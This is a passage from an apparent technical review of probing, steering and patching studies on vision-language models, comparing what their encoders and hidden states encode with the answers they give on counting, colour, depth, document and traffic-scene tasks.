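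The main comparison involved four models that differ in their vision encoder. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth encoder on labelled ImageNet photographs. Each encoder feeds the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna v1.5 through a small projector. The encoders kept their original weights in these models, so the direct readout and the full model start from the same features.

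Fu and colleagues used simple rules to get answers from the encoders' features, and only the depth task required training. For the three matching tasks, they chose the lettered point whose feature vector had the highest cosine similarity to the reference point's. To find the odd picture out, they compared one summary vector per picture and chose the picture least similar to the others. For painting style, they compared how strongly different features occur together, regardless of where in the painting they occur. For depth, they trained a small network on a separate set of photographs to predict depth maps from the encoder's features, then compared the average depth of the two objects.

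The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Chance | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Painting style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Odd picture out | about 32.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Depth | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
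| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The full models score clearly above chance only on depth, and most of that advantage remains when the image is blank. The models may be guessing from the question, which names the two objects, since some kinds of object are probably closer to the camera more often than others. On object affordance, the models score below chance, which can happen when a model keeps choosing an answer letter that is seldom correct.

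The models also chose each letter about as often with a blank image as with the real one. Fu and colleagues say this suggests that the models ignore the images. That goes slightly too far, because a model could answer individual questions differently when the image is blank and still have the same accuracy and letter frequencies. But the images rarely improved the answers.

DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when its features were read out directly, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them. On low-level matching, direct readout of DINOv2 scored 81.9%, while the full model scored 17.0%. A developer who compared encoders only by testing full models could easily discard the best one.

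According to the paper, only the projector in these four models was trained on image data, so the result may reflect a language model that never learned to handle pictures. However, the direct readout also did better for InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model. The four main models may also have been hampered by receiving several pictures stitched into one. Qwen-VL, which accepts separate pictures, scored 43.0% on the odd-picture task, or 45.2% after one worked example, which is above chance but below all four encoders (48.2% to 59.8%).

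### Damaged features, bad prompts or the language model

The visual features might deteriorate as they pass through the model. To test this, Fu and colleagues applied their readouts at the image positions after the projector and throughout the language model, for the matching tasks and painting style. Accuracy mostly did not fall until the last layer, where DINOv2's features became much worse on object affordance and painting style. In the model with the ImageNet encoder, painting style was easier to read in the later layers of the language model, although the full model answered only 53% of the questions correctly.

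This makes damage to the features an unlikely explanation. The readouts used only the image positions, so they don't show whether the information reached the answer position.

The prompt might also have caused the poor answers. To test this, the researchers placed one, five or ten trainable vectors before the prompt and optimised them on 1,000 examples of each task, with the rest of the model frozen. One vector helped slightly, and adding more made little further difference. Since these vectors can take values that no words would produce, a better-worded prompt probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

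Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, training 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, though the improvement on the odd-picture task was less notable. In the matching tasks, the tuned language model attended more to the marked points, especially in its fourth layer.

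Tuning the language model also made its choice of letters more balanced. Fu and colleagues measured this by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the letter frequencies to match those of the correct answers. For low-level matching, the distance was 0.494 before tuning, 0.121 after tuning the language model, 0.364 after tuning the projector and 0.500 after tuning the encoder. The distance does not measure accuracy, since random guessing gives a distance near zero if the correct letters are evenly distributed.

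The paper concludes that the language model is the limiting factor. That may well be true, but the language model could be the easiest component to repair without being the one at fault. For example, tuning could teach it to compensate for a projector that delivers features in an awkward format. The study did not include a more direct test, such as changing particular hidden states and observing the answers.

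### Where the dog breeds disappear

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also probed the end of the language model. They trained linear probes on the average output of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. The tasks were recognising common objects, dog breeds and bird species, counting up to four objects, and saying whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent.

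| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model output probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The projector loses little information. For dog breeds, probe accuracy drops sharply inside the language model, and the probe on the language model's output does almost as badly as the written answers. So there is no sign that LLaVA-1.5-7B still encodes the right breed in its output but fails to name it. However, the probe takes an average over token positions as its input, so it could miss a breed encoded at only one position.

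In InstructBLIP-7B, by contrast, much of the information reaches the language model's output but does not determine the answer. On bird species, a probe on that output scores 60.7%, while the model's answers score 13.0%. On common objects, the figures are 95.0% and 70.0%. The language model is the bottleneck in both models, but they would need different fixes.

A larger language model improves the answers somewhat. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of dog breeds correctly at 7 billion parameters and 49.4% at 34 billion, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at 90% to 91%. When Chandhok and colleagues replaced the background of photographs with plain white, the encoder probe's accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT-7B rose from 77.5% to 88.2%, but the accuracy of the model's answers rose only from 67.5% to 72.3%.

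To check that the probes were reading the model's features and not just learning the task, the researchers retrained the LLaVA-NeXT probes on randomly shuffled labels. These control probes scored 4.7–6.1% on dog breeds and 22.5–25.4% on relative position, all close to chance. This is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's random word tags, which a probe can learn by memorising. Shuffling labels between images leaves no pattern that carries over to new images, so any probe should fail on new images. The control can reveal test images that leaked into the training set, but not how much the probe learned about dog breeds from its own training examples.

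### Probes at the answer position

Two studies from 2026 used input-matched probes, which read only the answer position. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked yes/no questions about document-like images, such as whether a highlighted region was a title or whether a particular colour marked the lowest value in a chart. They trained probes at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. For every model and task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best probe identified page elements with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the model's answers. Probe accuracy often peaked in a middle layer, so some of the information had become harder for a probe to read by the final layer.

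In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to produce traffic scenes that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They tested six models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results with the object 5 metres away. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

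| Model | Question | Encoder probe, averaged (%) | Last-layer probe, answer position (%) | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | Which blinker is on? | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Which blinker is on? | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 |
| VST-RL (3B) | Which way is the bicycle moving? | 82.0 | 87.0 | 38.0 |

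Theodoridis and colleagues use these comparisons to divide failures into perceptual and cognitive ones. A failure is perceptual when the last layer does not linearly encode the information needed, as with Qwen3-VL-2B and the pedestrian. It is cognitive when the last layer does encode the information but the model doesn't match it to the right word, as with InternVL3.5-2B and the blinkers. A linear probe is a sensible test of the last layer because only the output head follows it, and that head is also linear.

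The word "perceptual" can be misleading, however. Ovis2.5-2B's encoder retained enough spatial structure for a probe to tell which way a nearby bicycle was moving, and the researchers attribute the model's failure to identify direction at short distances mainly to the language model. By their definition, this would still count as a perceptual failure to the extent that the last layer lacks the information.

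Some cognitive failures may depend on how the researchers asked for and scored the answer. Qwen3-VL-2B identified the blinker in every test image when the prompt listed "left" and "right" and asked for one word. When the researchers left out the options and compared the probabilities of the two words, its accuracy fell to 52%. In other cases the model may have given some of its probability to tokens related to the correct answer, such as "tw" when the answer was "Two". A small classifier trained on the logits could recover much of the accuracy gap between the probe and the model's answers.

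The researchers also steered the models along the directions their probes had found. For InternVL3.5-2B, this switched which blinker was mentioned in 26 of the 31 scene descriptions that had originally mentioned the correct one. The direction can therefore influence what the model writes, even though the model answers the blinker question at chance. But this is weak evidence that the model relies on that direction in normal operation, because the researchers counted a success if any of several steering strengths worked and report no comparison with random directions.

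### How much of the gap is task training?

Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on the task and the model wasn't. The comparison would be fairer if both had been trained on it, or neither.

Fu and colleagues' readouts mostly avoid this objection, but they had a different advantage over the full model, because the researchers gave them the coordinates of the marked points and a rule for comparing them. The full model had to find the points and their letters in the image, work out from the question what to compare, and connect the best match to a letter. It could fail at any of these steps even if its features made the comparison easy. Tuning the language model increased its attention to the marked points, which suggests finding them was part of the difficulty. The researchers used fine-tuning to locate the problem and do not claim that it closed the gap.

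Chandhok and colleagues trained their probes but did not fine-tune the models on the tasks. Their CLIP results give a rough estimate of how much this mattered. CLIP can classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing the picture's features with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat". On dog breeds, this method scored 84.0%, against 94.0% for a trained probe on CLIP's features. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a similar encoder, so task training might account for about 10 points of the 72-point gap between its encoder probe and its answers.

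By the same estimate, the probe's training could explain 24 of the 58 points in the gap for bird species. For counting, CLIP scored 49.0% without training and 93.5% with a probe, so the probe's training could explain the whole 12-point gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B. These figures are rough because CLIP's ability to match pictures with descriptions depends on its text encoder as well as its visual features.

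The researchers suspect that the models had too little relevant training. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds. This would explain why the language model doesn't use the encoder's information about breeds, but the encoder would still contain that information. This explanation undermines the stronger claim that the model has already worked out the breed and merely fails to report it.

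In the document study, Kawasaki and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-32B on each task and then training new probes. Each pair in the table below gives the percentage accuracy of the best probe at the answer position, then that of the model's answers. The last column shows the smallest gap they achieved with any fine-tuning schedule, including those that trained only some layers.

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning all layers | Smallest gap (points) |
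|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8 / 68.0 | 96.6 / 92.3 | 2.5 |
| Checking a word's spelling | 79.8 / 54.4 | 84.4 / 68.1 | 10.0 |
| Page elements | 92.9 / 66.5 | 92.9 / 83.4 | 5.0 |
| Charts | 70.5 / 63.3 | 72.2 / 66.5 | 4.2 |

Tuning all layers of the language model reduced the gap on colours and shapes from 25 points to 4, so most of that gap came from a lack of task training. A 16-point gap remained on spelling. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap on every task without closing it on any. The remaining gap may not be permanent, because the probe reads a hidden state at the answer position with a single linear layer, and later layers of the model could in principle learn to pass on the same result.

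The choice of questions also affected these figures. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. A larger model from the same family probably also does unusually badly on these examples. A trained probe might benefit, since on yes/no questions it could learn to reverse the smaller model's typical mistakes. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to how often Qwen2.5-VL-32B would fail on ordinary documents.

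The traffic study did not fine-tune any models on its questions, but some already had specialised training. VST-3B, a model trained for spatial tasks, identified the blinker in 58% of images after supervised training and 81% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The last-layer probe scored at least 98% after both stages. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, answered at chance although the probe scored 89.2%.

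### Models that succeed where the probe fails

A probe can fail to find information that is present, as happened on the relative-position task. The encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50.5%, and Chandhok and colleagues concluded that the vision encoder had lost information about how objects were arranged. Yet the full model answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. It could not have done this from the text alone, because Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5 is based, scored 25.6% without an image. The encoder's output must have contained more information about position than the probe found.

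The probe probably missed it because its input was the average of all the image patches. Averaging discards the order of the patches, so a probe can detect a dog and a cat in a picture but may not be able to tell which is on the left. The traffic scenes support this explanation. Probes on averaged encoder features were close to chance on the truck's blinkers, although Qwen3-VL-2B answered every question correctly. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the encoder probe for Qwen3-VL-2B covered about 73% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy.

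Probes on image positions can also fail because the hidden states there contain no information about the question. Kawasaki and colleagues found that such probes stayed near 50% accuracy for most models and tasks. Their prompts put the image before the question, and the language model's image positions cannot use text that comes later. The hidden states at those positions are the same whether the question is "Is the background black?" or "Is the background white?", so they can encode the background's colour but not whether the answer is yes or no.

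Too few training examples can have the same effect. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, tested 570 visual attributes in Qwen3-VL-4B, with 16 positive and 16 negative training examples for each. They list the five attributes with the largest gap in the model's favour:

| Attribute | Best linear probe (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 59.5 | 93.2 |
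| Black-haired | 61.0 | 93.9 |
| Laughing | 65.9 | 95.1 |
| Pale blue | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| Bright blue | 67.0 | 94.3 |

The paper calls these attributes "nonlinearly decodable", but it also notes that hair or a laughing mouth covers only a few patches, so averaging over the whole object may dilute the signal. Another result suggests that an ordinary probe can also miss a better linear readout because it has too few training examples. The researchers built a second linear readout from the model itself by approximating how its answer changes when the visual tokens change slightly. In a test with four colours, this readout scored 72.5%, while an ordinary probe trained on 16 examples per colour scored 55.0% on the same averaged vectors.

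Sometimes the information becomes easier to decode later in the model. When a pedestrian was 50 metres away, probe accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B, on a scale from chance to perfect, rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The encoder processes the picture without the question, but the language model can use the question to pick out the relevant details. A weak probe result at the encoder may therefore underestimate what the full model can do with the same features.

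Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, found a similar pattern for the usual colours of objects, such as yellow for bananas. They converted pictures to grayscale and evened out the brightness, then tested probes on kinds of object missing from the training data. With ten colours to choose from, the best probe on the base-sized DINOv2 encoder was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. In some full models, training with a language model made the usual colour harder to decode from the vision encoder, but it became decodable again after the projector or inside the language model. A grayscale banana contains no yellow, so the later layers may be recognising the banana and supplying its colour from what they learned in training.

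## Counting objects: the right count inside, the wrong number in the answer

Each picture in a counting test has one correct count, and open models make plenty of errors to study. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models often encode the correct count even when they answer with a different one. Their evidence comes from probes, a comparison of the probes' directions, steering, and a method for correcting the answers.

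### Three probes on one hidden state

The study covers the models InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers made four sets of 1,170 images, each showing one to nine shapes of a fixed size on a white background. The sets differ in whether colour and shape vary within an image. A fifth set contains the photographs from the CountBench benchmark that show at most nine objects.

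At every layer, the researchers trained three probes on the hidden state at the answer position. The first predicted the true count, the second the model's own answer, and the third whether that answer was wrong. They also tried four types of probe. The simplest computed one weighted sum and rounded it to a whole number. Logistic regression used separate weights for each count, a circular probe projected the state onto a plane and estimated the count from the angle, and the fourth type was a small neural network.

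El-Shangiti and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions for a class that are right with the share of that class's members it finds. The rounded sum was unreliable, but the other types generally scored above 80% for both the true count and the model's answer, and were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. True-count probes levelled off in earlier layers, while answer probes peaked near the end of the network. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the correct count well before it selects an answer.

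InternVL2-1B was an exception, because probes for its answers scored only around 60–65% while the error probes scored above 90%. The paper suggests that it is easier to decode whether the model will err than which number it will give. But InternVL2-1B was wrong on about 74% of the synthetic images, so a detector that always predicted an error would already have an F1 of about 85% for the error class.

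The probe's low score for predicting the model's answers is odd, because the output head is linear. If the number is the first token of the reply, a linear probe on the last layer should be able to predict it with enough training data. The prompt puts the word "count" in angle brackets, so the model may sometimes have begun its reply with a bracket instead of the number. Or the 936 training images in each set may have been too few.

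### Is the count decodable when the answer is wrong?

The claim that the model encodes the correct count but gives a wrong answer depends on the images it miscounts. On images it counts correctly, the true count and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could score well just by decoding the model's answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't report F1 scores separately for right and wrong answers.

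The overall scores still set a lower limit. Suppose the model answers a share a of the images correctly and the probe is right on a share p. Even if the probe is right on every image the model gets right, it must also be right on at least

(p − a) / (1 − a)

of those the model gets wrong. The nine counts are equally common, so F1 should be close to accuracy here. InternVL2-1B averaged 26% on the synthetic images, and a probe with 80% accuracy would therefore have to be right on at least 73% of its errors. For Qwen3-VL-2B, which averaged 69%, the same probe might be right on only 36%. The evidence for a decodable correct count behind wrong answers is therefore good for InternVL2-1B and much weaker for Qwen3-VL-2B.

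Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) introduced the three-probe method in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* and handled this problem better. They asked the text model Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers and built a dataset in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, so they must have been right on at least 80% of the errors. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly, but they could decode the sum only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, which is a weaker claim than saying the model contains a clean representation of the correct answer.

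A probe's success at decoding the count doesn't show that the model has counted. When all the shapes in the images are the same size and kind, the coloured area is proportional to their number, so a probe might read the count from the amount of colour. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier counting study on similar grounds, saying that linear probes can easily reach over 99% accuracy on such simple images before the language model has processed anything. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' own tests, neural-network probes on the vision encoder often peaked by its fifth to tenth layer.

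### Comparing the directions the probes use

El-Shangiti and colleagues next asked whether the true-count probe and the answer probe read the same part of the hidden state. They compared the probes' weights as follows:

1. Take the two weight matrices. In logistic regression, each has one row of weights per count.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the k main directions of each matrix. Write them as the columns of A for the true-count probe and B for the answer probe, with all columns of length 1 and at right angles within each matrix.
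3. Compute the singular values ρ₁, …, ρₖ of AᵀB. These are the canonical correlations, the cosines of the angles between the best-matching directions in the two sets.
4. Average them: score = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k.

When each probe has one direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions. For example, in a hidden state with two coordinates, if the true-count probe's direction is (1, 0) and the answer probe's is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6. If the answer probe's direction is (0, 1), the score is 0. A score near 1 means that the probes use almost the same directions, and a score near 0 means that their directions are nearly at right angles.

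The circular and neural-network probes scored near 0. Linear probes scored higher, though alignment was still limited for logistic regression. Scores could be low even when the two probes came from neighbouring layers. The paper concludes that information about the true count is only weakly connected to the directions that determine the answer.

The score alone cannot support that conclusion. In the earlier example of a hidden state that holds the same label twice, (y, y), a probe that reads the first coordinate and one that reads the second always make the same prediction, but their score is 0. Conversely, probes that read along the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) score 1, although one could predict "four" exactly when the other predicts "three".

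The comparison also lacks a baseline for two probes trained on the same labels from different random starting points. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Neural-network probes can find many equally good solutions, so two of them might have a cosine near 0 even when trained on identical labels.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B make the low alignment between its two probes look more like a property of the probes than a reason for counting errors. The model's answers matched the true count on 82% of the synthetic images on average, so the two probes had mostly the same training labels. Yet their alignment was probably low, because scores can't be negative and an average near 0 over all four models leaves little room for a high score from this one.

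### Steering towards the true answer

The steering experiment used only InternVL2-1B. For each image, the researchers took the model's answer ŷ and the true count y, and looked up the logistic probe's weight vectors for both. They then changed the hidden state h at the answer position, in the layer where the probe worked best:

u = (w(y) − w(ŷ)) / ‖w(y) − w(ŷ)‖

h′ = h + α · (‖h‖ / √n) · u

Here n is the number of coordinates in h, and α sets the strength of the push. If the model answered "six" for a picture of eight objects, u points from the probe's direction for six towards its direction for eight.

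Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy from about 27% to nearly 46% on images with mixed colours and shapes, and by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets. Random directions had little effect at low strengths and reduced accuracy at higher ones. Very strong steering along the probe's direction also reduced accuracy.

The experimenter needs the correct answer to compute u. The result shows that the probe's directions can move the output towards a chosen number, but not that the model normally reads the count from them. A direction that simply made the word "eight" more likely would also pass this test, whether or not the model had detected eight objects.

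The pushes were also large. The researchers tried strengths (α) from 5 to 65, and in a hidden state with 900 coordinates, α = 30 adds a vector as long as the state itself.

Random directions are a weak control because they contain no information about the label. Steering towards a randomly chosen wrong count and seeing whether the model gives that number would be more informative. Replacing y with the probe's own prediction would remove the need for the label, and answers have been corrected without labels in a study of emotion in speech. The formula leaves u undefined when the model is already right, since the difference is then zero. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't explain how they treated those images.

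### Asking again when the error probe fires

Their correction method re-prompts the model instead of editing its hidden states. If the error probe estimates the probability of a mistake at 0.5 or more, the researchers show the model its previous answer, tell it "That's definitely wrong" and ask for the correct count. Otherwise they keep the first answer. They compare this with re-prompting on every image and on the same number of randomly chosen images. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy.

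| Model and images | First answer | Ask again about all | Ask again at random | Ask again when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed colours and shapes | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed colours and shapes | 79.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
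| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.2 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

The probe contributed little to the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B. Asking the model again about every image raised accuracy slightly more, and asking again about randomly selected images raised it by 11.1 points. The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B, which lost accuracy on the mixed images when the researchers questioned every answer. Across the 16 combinations of model and synthetic dataset, the average gain was 5.3 points.

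Even for InternVL2-1B, the second answer rarely recovered the count that the probe could decode. Once a wrong answer is ruled out, eight other numbers remain, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected only 8% to 11% of the errors the probes flagged on three of the four synthetic sets, and about 16% on the fourth. Much of its gain could therefore come from guessing again where the first answer was wrong while leaving most correct answers unchanged. InternVL2-4B did better than chance on the mixed images, correcting about 26% of flagged errors.

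Sun and colleagues got similar results with this method on steps in arithmetic word problems. Their probe flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. The best prompts corrected 11.8% of the errors and left all the correct steps unchanged.

The error probe may also be detecting difficult images. Models make more mistakes when there are more objects, so a probe could predict errors from how crowded the image looks, without any information about the exact count. El-Shangiti and colleagues accept that this probably explains the high scores of error probes on the vision encoder, but a probe at the answer position could use the same shortcut. They could have tested for this by checking whether the probe separates right from wrong answers among images with the same number of objects.

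Two results suggest that the error probe detects something more specific than difficulty. First, some of the detectors flag an error when the true-count probe and the answer probe disagree, and these gave about the same gains as a classifier trained directly on errors. Second, asking InternVL2-1B again when its output probabilities were spread widely over different tokens lowered accuracy on two of the four synthetic sets, while asking again when the error probe flagged an answer raised it on all four. The error probe is useful for deciding which answers to recheck even if it works partly by recognising hard images.

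### From stones to number words

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the step that converts a visual quantity into a number token. They trained a small model to count black stones on a 19 × 19 Go board, with white stones as distractors. The model also learned to count characters in text up to 99, but the boards it saw in training had at most 49 black stones. After training, it counted perfectly up to 99 in text and up to 49 on the board, but its accuracy on boards with 50 to 99 black stones was zero.

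Their probe looks at each of the board's 361 positions and predicts whether it holds a black stone. Adding up the predictions gives what the paper calls the hidden number:

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

where z is the state at one position and f is 1 if the probe finds a black stone there and 0 otherwise. The probe learned only from boards with up to 49 stones, yet the sum was correct all the way to 120.

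This is good evidence that the encoder distinguishes the stones. But the addition happens outside the model, so this result doesn't show that the model has computed a total. Each stone is exactly the size of one image patch, which makes the probe's task very easy. El-Shangiti and colleagues' probe is a harder test in this respect, because it has to find the number in a single hidden state.

Two other experiments test more directly what the model does with the stones. In the first, Pang and colleagues masked positions where the probe had found a stone, so that the model could no longer attend to them. Masking up to three stones lowered the answer by exactly the number masked in almost every case, and masking five did so about three-quarters of the time. This result meets the definition of use, and the intervention does not contain the correct answer. However, the experiment covers only boards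 with up to 49 stones, where the model already counts correctly.

In the second, a version of the model had to say whether a board and a piece of text contained the same number of items. It was right more than 70% of the time for boards with 50 to 99 stones, where chance is 50%, though it had seen no such boards in training. So some information about larger quantities reaches the language model and affects its output. That information may not include the exact total, because an approximate quantity could be enough to distinguish two numbers that are far apart.

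Pang and colleagues conclude that models learn separate representations of number for images and text. As evidence, they report that the attention heads needed for counting stones and for counting characters did not overlap in 73.6% of cases. The small language model has only two layers with two heads each, according to the paper's appendix. If each task needed one head, chosen at random from these four, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time.

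They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 6 × 6 boards. It counted characters much better than stones, and its accuracy at counting stones fell steeply when there were more than five and approached zero by 15. Probes for individual stones were over 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model, and their accuracy declined mildly in the last 20. The same caution applies, since these probes locate stones but do not count them.

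In an earlier study, *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) also traced errors to the output layer, and raised accuracy by up to 21% by fine-tuning that layer alone. Che and colleagues improved counting by training attention weights throughout the language model and sharpening selected heads. As with the fine-tuning experiments on image questions, these gains don't show which component caused the errors.

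Patching gives better evidence of which positions carry the count. Che and colleagues patched between images that differed in the number of dots, such as three and five. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the image positions before about layer 15 changed the answer to the other image's count. After that, the effect moved to the last position of the prompt and peaked at layer 23 of 28. The model therefore uses a count at that last position, but the experiment doesn't establish that the correct count is there when the model answers wrongly.

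### Newer models and pointing aids

Pang and colleagues predict that more data alone won't solve the problem and that models will need designs or training that unify their representations of number. In October 2026, Jia, Geng and colleagues reported results in *Give the Model a Finger* that count against such a general limit. They tested nine models on black dots and on photographs, and measured each model's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which its smoothed accuracy stayed at 80% or more.

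| Model | Counting range (dots) | Accuracy on photographs of 8–80 objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, even though the prompt asked only for a number. It may therefore count in steps, which a model that answers immediately cannot do. Jia and colleagues had no access to its hidden states, so they could not check whether it contained the correct count when it still answered wrongly.

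They also let the models place numbered tags on the objects and look at the tagged picture before answering. The only clear gain on photographs of two to ten objects was Qwen3-VL-32B's, whose accuracy rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. On dots, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 18%. Models that placed tags imprecisely tended to lose accuracy.

Researchers can use the tags to intervene on closed models. In one experiment, they secretly removed a correct tag before returning the picture to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of runs, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags also in 84% of runs. GPT-5 mini replaced the missing tag in only 33% of runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash appears to rely partly on the tags to reach its answer.

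## Colour questions: when what is expected overrides what is seen

When a model miscounts dots, its wrong number could be almost anything. When it is asked the colour of a blue banana, researchers know in advance that the likely wrong answer is yellow, the usual colour of bananas. They can therefore follow two competing answers through the network, blue from the picture and yellow from the model's prior, meaning what it learned about bananas in training.

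Many of these experiments use Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected pictures of everyday objects on white backgrounds and changed each object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. In a second set they resized objects, so that a fly might be larger than a strawberry.

Models usually report the altered colour correctly. Asked "What color is this strawberry?", LLaVA-Next-7B was right on 81.7% of recoloured pictures and 82.1% of normal ones. The figures were 83.7% and 85.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 82.6% and 86.8% for Janus-Pro-7B. Golovanevsky and colleagues say the errors were typically disagreements over hue, such as gold against yellow, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model gave the object's usual colour. The opposite mistake was more common. When shown a recoloured object and asked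 what colour most such objects are, the three models gave the usual colour only 38% to 47% of the time.

### One banana, layer by layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models of up to 72 billion parameters on 493 recoloured and 727 resized objects. They applied the logit lens to the answer position at every layer ℓ. For the blue banana, this gives b(ℓ), the highest logit of any form of "blue", and y(ℓ), the highest logit of any form of "yellow". Leaving aside some further conditions, the crossover layer is

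ℓ* = the smallest ℓ for which b(ℓ) > y(ℓ) and b(ℓ + 1) > y(ℓ + 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yellow" leads "blue" 7 to 5 at layer 12, but "blue" leads 9 to 8 at layer 13 and 12 to 8 at layer 14. The crossover layer is then 13. The researchers count a success if "blue" is still ahead at the last layer and a failure if "yellow" is.

On colour, the average crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus-Pro-7B and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B. Its position predicted success poorly. LLaVA-OneVision-7B crossed over at 60% of its depth and succeeded on 96% of the items, while InternVL2-8B crossed over at 66% and succeeded on 58%. Larger versions of the weakest models did better. InternVL2 rose from 58% at 8 billion parameters to 87% at 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL rose from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion.

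The size results are less reliable. When the researchers asked "Which is smaller?" instead of "Which is bigger?", agreement fell to 48–54%, about chance. They suspect the models were partly matching keywords.

### Comparing successes and failures

If the model fails because it never registered the blue, its hidden states should carry less colour information in failures than in successes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained linear probes on seven of the models, and about 10% of the way through the network these already had AUROCs between 0.865 (LLaVA-Next-7B) and 1.000. They also measured the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and the original one:

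d = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖

Each pair in the table gives successes first, then failures. The probe column shows the probe's average confidence at about 10% depth, and the distances are measured three-quarters of the way to the crossover.

| Model | Items | Probe confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro-7B | 434 / 59 | 0.990 / 0.991 | 178.84 / 176.85 |
| InternVL2-8B | 281 / 212 | 0.958 / 0.961 | 43.97 / 45.76 |
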